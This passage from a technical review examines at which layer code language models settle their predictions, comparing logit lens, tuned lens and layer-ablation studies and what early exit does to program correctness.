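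Matching the full model's program is also different from producing a working one. The early-exit version may use `i` where the full model uses `idx` and still work. But a single wrong token can break a program. In a binary search, `while low < high` instead of `while low <= high` can skip the last remaining element, so the search may miss a value that is in the list. If the function has 60 tokens, the faulty version still matches the correct one on more than 98% of them.

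Two experiments outside programming suggest how large the effect is in practice. In one, Kaplan used sixty arithmetic problems that each of three models answered correctly when run in full. With early exit, in the configuration with the highest share of acceptable tokens, each model got fewer than half right (between 10 and 28). If each token had a 90% chance of being acceptable, less than 1% of 50-token answers (an assumed length) would contain only acceptable tokens. The models did much better than that, so many of the differences must have been harmless or clustered.

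The other experiment is closer to code. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model to turn everyday requests into structured JSON commands, and counted an output as correct only if it matched entirely. Accuracy was 79.4% when exiting at layer 12 and 62.9% at layer 6, compared with 82.9% when the full model checked the drafts. The acceptance rate at layer 6 implies about 94% agreement per token. If mismatches were independent, only 16% of 30-token commands (again an assumed length) would be unchanged, so the formula again greatly underestimates how many outputs stay the same.

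A wrong token may do more harm in code than in a short command, because programs are longer and later lines depend on earlier ones. If the tokens that lower layers get right are mostly operators and punctuation, which settled early in PolyCoder, the mismatches will be mainly in names and values, which often determine what a program does. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ilager and colleagues ran the completed code. Running HumanEval's tests on programs generated at several exit thresholds, and recording token agreement for the same programs, would show how much agreement is needed for a program to work.

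## How far the measured depth depends on the method

The measured depth at which a code model's final prediction emerges ranges from about a fifth to about nine tenths of the way up the layers. The table lists the measurements from shallowest to deepest. It leaves out models trained for early exit, because that training moves predictions to lower layers.

| Study | Model | Readout | Target token | Criterion | Tokens counted | Relative depth |
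| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Java, 12 layers | Trained exit heads | Token in the file | Lowest correct layer, mean | Those that some layer gets right | 0.21 |
| Mekkes | PolyCoder 400M, 24 layers | Tuned lens | Token in the file | First correct layer, typical | Correct final predictions, without white space | 0.25 and 0.33 |
| Keeler | CodeGen, 20 layers | Tuned lens | Token in the file | First match, mean | Those that some layer gets right | 0.28 to 0.31 |
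| Kargaran and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B, 32 layers | Logit lens | Correct next token | Probability starts to rise | All, in translated code | 0.47 |
| Elhoushi and colleagues | Llama 7B, 32 layers | Logit lens | Model's own token | Earliest match, mean | All, in one completion | 0.73 |
| Haider and colleagues | PolyCoder 2.7B, 32 layers | Feed-forward output | Model's final token | Agreement starts to rise steeply | All, in Python and Go | 0.78 |
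| Miller and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B, 32 layers | Logit lens | Correct next token | First match and settling, medians | `))` after nested calls | 0.81 |
| Haider and colleagues | CodeGen-Mono 2.7B, 32 layers | Feed-forward output | Model's final token | Agreement starts to rise steeply | All, in Python | About 0.9 |

Two studies used the same readout on CodeLlama-7B but measured depths of 0.47 and 0.81. One recorded when the correct token's average probability began to rise, the other when that token became the top prediction, and their prompts had little in common. The criterion and the choice of tokens can therefore strongly affect the measured depth even when the model and readout are the same.

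The three lowest figures all come from trained readouts. But the same three studies also compared predictions with the actual tokens in the file and averaged only over tokens that the model, or at least one layer, got right. The table can't show which of these choices made the figures low.

### Two depths for PolyCoder

PolyCoder is the best test case because two studies measured it and got very different results. In the 32-layer version, agreement began to rise slowly after layer 20 and steeply after layer 25. In the 24-layer version, typical predictions were already correct at layers 6 and 8.

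Some of this gap arises because one figure covers only correct predictions and the other covers all predictions, so both can be accurate. As an invented example, suppose that in a 24-layer model, 45 of 100 positions settle on the correct token at layer 6, 15 do so at layer 20, and 40 settle on a wrong token at layer 22. The median depth of a correct prediction is layer 6, but agreement with the final output rises from 45% at layer 19 to 100% at layer 22.

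The wrong predictions cause most of that late jump. Real models may behave similarly, since many of CodeGPT's wrong predictions appeared only at the last layer. Such positions add to the late rise in Haider and colleagues' curve, but Mekkes's averages exclude them.

The choice of target and the exclusion of failures can't explain all of the difference in measured depth. In the example, agreement is 45% at layer 6. If layers 6 and 8 are medians, as the box plots in the thesis suggest, then at least half of PolyCoder's correct predictions are in place by layer 8 and stay there. These predictions match the final output, so if the model is right on 60% of tokens (an assumed figure), agreement at layer 8 must be at least 30%. Even if the "first correct layer" rule dropped a third of the correct tokens because their predictions changed back and forth, the minimum would still be 20%.

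The same relative depth in the larger PolyCoder is around layer 11. At that layer, agreement had fallen from its early peak and had not yet begun to rise again, and Haider and colleagues describe it only as non-zero. Either the larger model predicts later, or the readout missed predictions that were already present.

The readout could have this effect because it covers only the feed-forward output and because it has no learned map. The single-line inputs could also matter, because they leave attention little earlier code to copy names from.

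Running the smaller PolyCoder once on Mekkes's inputs would distinguish between these explanations. At every layer and position, researchers would record the top token from the feed-forward output, the raw logit lens and the tuned lens, and compare all three with the model's final token at that position.

- If the logit lens agrees early and the feed-forward output does not, the cause is reading only one part of the sum.
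- If only the tuned lens agrees early, the cause is the learned map.
- If all three agree early, the difference must come from the size of the model or the length of the context.

Part of the work may not require running the model. Mekkes published the intermediate results along with the code, so it should be possible to rescore the tuned lens predictions against PolyCoder's own final token.

### A learned map in 32-billion-parameter models

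In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) compared a learned map with the logit lens on the same layers of general models, a comparison that has not been made for PolyCoder. They trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and tested on held-out text.

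In the two largest models, the learned map ranked the final token first, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. The logit lens ranked it first at about 1% of positions in the same layers. Elsewhere the paper gives 28–33% for the learned map at layer 1, without explaining the difference.

| Part of the model | Share of the layers | Final token ranks first, learned map | Final token ranks first, logit lens |
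| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 20% | 20% to 35% | About 1% |
| Middle | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3% to 10% |
| Upper | 21% | Higher still | 30% to 50% |

These models appear to predict almost nothing until the last fifth of their layers when only the logit lens is used, but more than half of the final tokens are readable by then with the learned map. If code models behave the same way, a difference this large could account for nearly the whole gap between the two PolyCoder studies.

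Lombardo and colleagues did not choose the three parts by looking at accuracy. They took the $k$ directions in the residual stream that each layer's map corrects most strongly, and compared neighbouring layers by the angles $\theta_r$ between the two sets of directions:

$$\mathrm{similarity}_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r.$$

This similarity rose through the lower layers, stayed nearly level in the middle and fell near the top. They interpret the fall as the model rewriting its prediction into a form that the unembedding can decode. Near the top, the map also has little left to correct, so the strongest directions of its correction could vary a lot from layer to layer, which may contribute to the fall.

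The study also gives a rough idea of how much model size matters. The upper part took up nearly the same number of layers in small and large models, while the middle part grew with depth. If PolyCoder's upper part took seven layers at either size (an invented number), it would begin at a relative depth of 0.71 in the 24-layer version and 0.78 in the 32-layer one, a much smaller difference than that between 0.25 and 0.78. Relative depth is therefore not a neutral scale, since the same final seven layers appear to begin later in a deeper model.

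None of these numbers is specific to code. Files from GitHub made up about 4% of the maps' training text and 5% of the text held out for evaluation, and the paper reports only averages over all its sources. Since Kaplan found that a readout trained on prose worked badly on code, a map trained on code might give quite different results.

### Whether a learned map reveals a prediction or computes one

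Lombardo and colleagues conclude that predictive information is present from the earliest layers but that the unembedding does not decode it. In one sense the information must be present, because the input text already contains everything the model will use. The dispute is over how much of the prediction the map itself computes.

At layer 1, the map may only have learned which token usually follows the current one, such as a dot after `self` in Python, before the model has begun to predict anything.

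Lombardo and colleagues' checks don't settle this. The maps had nearly the same error on held-out text as on training text, so they did not merely memorise examples, but a rule such as "a full stop follows `self`" also works on new text. A more useful control would train the same kind of map on the vector before the first layer, which holds no more than the current token and perhaps its position. If that map found the model's final prediction at 18% of positions and the layer-1 map found it at 20%, layer 1 would account for only two percentage points. The published curves start at layer 1, so they lack this baseline.

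Even though the tuned lens learns only from the model's own output, its map at layer 6 can learn to imitate what layers 7 to 24 usually do, because all the layers contribute to that output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead argues that the lens can't learn anything the model has not already computed, because it learns only from that output.

The paper's experiment is more persuasive than the argument. The models were given sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose symbols depend on an unobserved state. The best possible prediction for this process is known exactly. Under the tuned lens, predictions came closest to it at early-to-middle layers, and later layers moved the output slightly away. Since the lens never had access to the right answers, a good prediction seems to have been readable before the final layer. The paper suggests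 that the later layers restore patterns learned in ordinary training that don't suit the artificial process.

Another explanation is that an affine map is too simple to reproduce all the errors in the final output, so training it to imitate that output may average out some of them. This probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the probabilities of the hidden states were also easiest to decode in early-to-middle layers.

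*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes how the tuned lens could predict an output before the model has computed it. Some directions in an early vector may correlate with information that attention adds later, and the lens can use them to predict the result. For example, functions often return a variable named `result`, so after `return` a lens might predict that name several layers before attention brings in information from the line where this function defines the variable.

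The paper's alternative, the OCA lens, blocks further information from earlier positions from reaching the vector after the chosen layer. The model's own later feed-forward sub-layers then finish the prediction. In the paper's tests, this lens had a lower prediction error than the tuned lens and used far fewer learned values. It also did better at every layer on the two measures Belrose and colleagues had proposed for checking whether a lens relies on the same features as the model.

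The OCA lens runs the later feed-forward sub-layers, so it shows whether a vector contains enough context to produce the answer, whether or not the model has already turned that context into a token. Separating these two steps would be helpful for code. If the OCA lens returned the right variable name from layer 10, attention would have finished gathering the necessary context by then, even if the logit lens did not return the name until layer 25.

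Belrose and colleagues found that the directions most important to the tuned lens also mattered to the model, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the tuned lens's early preference for common words did not come simply from the training loss. The tuned lens could still turn a real feature into a token at an earlier layer than the model does. It seems safest to treat a tuned lens depth as an early estimate and a logit lens depth as a late one. On that basis, a typical correct prediction in PolyCoder probably emerges after layer 8 of 24 but well before the last quarter of the layers.

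### Removing and swapping layers

Even a perfect readout would not show whether the model has finished computing its prediction once a layer agrees with the final output. Testing this requires changing the layers above it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* with four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They either deleted one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They tested the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large, mostly English text collection.

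The altered models kept 72–95% of the original top predictions, except after changes to the first layer and some changes to the last. Without the first layer, predictions became close to random. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

Belrose and colleagues had also deleted layers and found that only the first was crucial. This conflicts with Lad and colleagues' result for the last layer, possibly because the two studies removed it differently. Lad and colleagues replaced a layer's contribution with zero, and they mention that Belrose and colleagues had proposed using its average instead, which preserves the constant offset that later computation may rely on.

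If a prediction survives the loss of a layer, that doesn't necessarily mean it was already finished at that layer. The middle layers were the easiest to remove, and the logit lens shows that the models make little visible progress towards the final token in the first half. Many predictions survived the deletion of layers that ran before the token was readable, so the remaining layers can evidently make up for a missing one.

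An early exit is also a much larger change than deleting a single layer, because it removes every layer above the exit. If deleting any one of ten upper layers changed 5% of predictions, and each layer affected different positions, removing all ten could change 50%.

Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four overlapping stages. The lowest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the context without predicting much. From about the midpoint, neurons that strongly raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and they are densest about 85% of the way through the layers. In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them. The evidence for the stages is mostly correlational, and Lad and colleagues call it tentative.

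The last stage matters because the probabilities can change while the top token stays the same. In some Pythia models, the logit lens distribution became less certain in the final layers. Suppose `name` has a probability of 95% at layer 28 and 60% at layer 32, the final layer. It is the top token at both layers, so both count as a match when measuring agreement. But a code editor that hides suggestions below 80% would show `name` if the model exited at layer 28 and hide it if the model ran in full.

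CodeLlama's closing parentheses are a similar case in code, since `))` had typically settled as the top prediction before the layers that added most to its lead over `)`.

### The "hard decision layer"

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) make a stronger claim for multiple-choice questions, that each model commits to its answer at one particular layer. They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four collections. They used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at every layer, then looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's final answer improved most.

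These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a collection of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Decision layer | Relative depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 0.69 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

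(The paper's captions disagree on whether "before" and "after" are averages over several layers or readings from one.)

Every such curve has a steepest point, so the interesting results are how sharp the change is in Qwen3 and how little the steepest layer varies between collections. That layer was the same for all four collections in Qwen3 and Mistral, and for three of the four in Llama and Granite. Fine-tuning did not change this layer in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, Llama's steepest layer moved from 23 to 18, which matches its layer for the other collections.

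For Qwen3, the choice of letter appears complete at layer 25, where the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.01, compared with 2.42 one layer earlier. The other three models still gained 8 to 17 percentage points after their decision layers. Qwen3's result also depended on the format. When the options had Roman numerals instead of letters, its accuracy on another collection was 57% after layer 25 and 77% after the final layer.

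Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not remove or replace any layer, so their study is not causal evidence. They suggest that developers could discard the layers above the decision layer, up to 44% of the model in Llama's case, but did not test this. Accuracy close to chance before the decision layer may also reflect the limits of the logit lens. If a learned map could decode the answer at layer 15 of Qwen3, layer 25 would be where the unembedding becomes able to decode the answer, not where the model determines it.

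In multiple choice, the ranking covers only four letters, whereas in code completion it covers the whole vocabulary. The test closest to code completion used school mathematics problems, for which Qwen3 wrote out its solution. The top token again stabilised around layer 25, but less sharply.

### Interventions on code models

No one appears to have repeated the layer deletions and swaps on a code language model or looked for a hard decision layer in one. Researchers have instead removed language-specific neurons from Qwen2.5-Coder and amplified attention heads in CodeLlama. Those experiments identify components that affect the output but don't test whether a prediction is complete once it becomes readable.

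Haider and colleagues also searched the two models whose agreement they measured for neurons that responded strongly to a particular library, and disabled those neurons in all layers at once. Disabling the NumPy neurons lowered CodeGen-Mono's accuracy directly after `np.` from 61.1% to 41.1%, but only from 61.5% to 58.1% on lines without NumPy. The effect was less specific for Java's `.get(` in PolyCoder, where accuracy fell by 24 points on the chosen calls and by 11 on other code.

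The paper does not make clear how many neurons the experiment disabled. It reports that the search for NumPy left 114,020 neurons, more than a third of the total, but also that the experiment disabled only a small percentage. The search pattern, as printed, would also match the word `input`, because a full stop in a regular expression stands for any character.

Haider and colleagues disabled neurons throughout the model, so their result does not show how the effect depends on depth. A simple change would be to repeat the experiment with only the neurons in layers 1 to 15 of CodeGen-Mono, where the readout showed no agreement with the final output. If accuracy after `np.` still fell sharply, the lower layers would be contributing to the prediction even though this is not visible in the readout.

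Measuring how much a settled prediction depends on the layers above it requires a different test. One could take tokens that the logit lens shows as settled at layer 20, replace each higher layer's output with its average, first one layer at a time and then all together, and record how many predictions change. Doing this separately for punctuation, keywords and names would show whether the tokens that become readable early also depend least on the upper layers.
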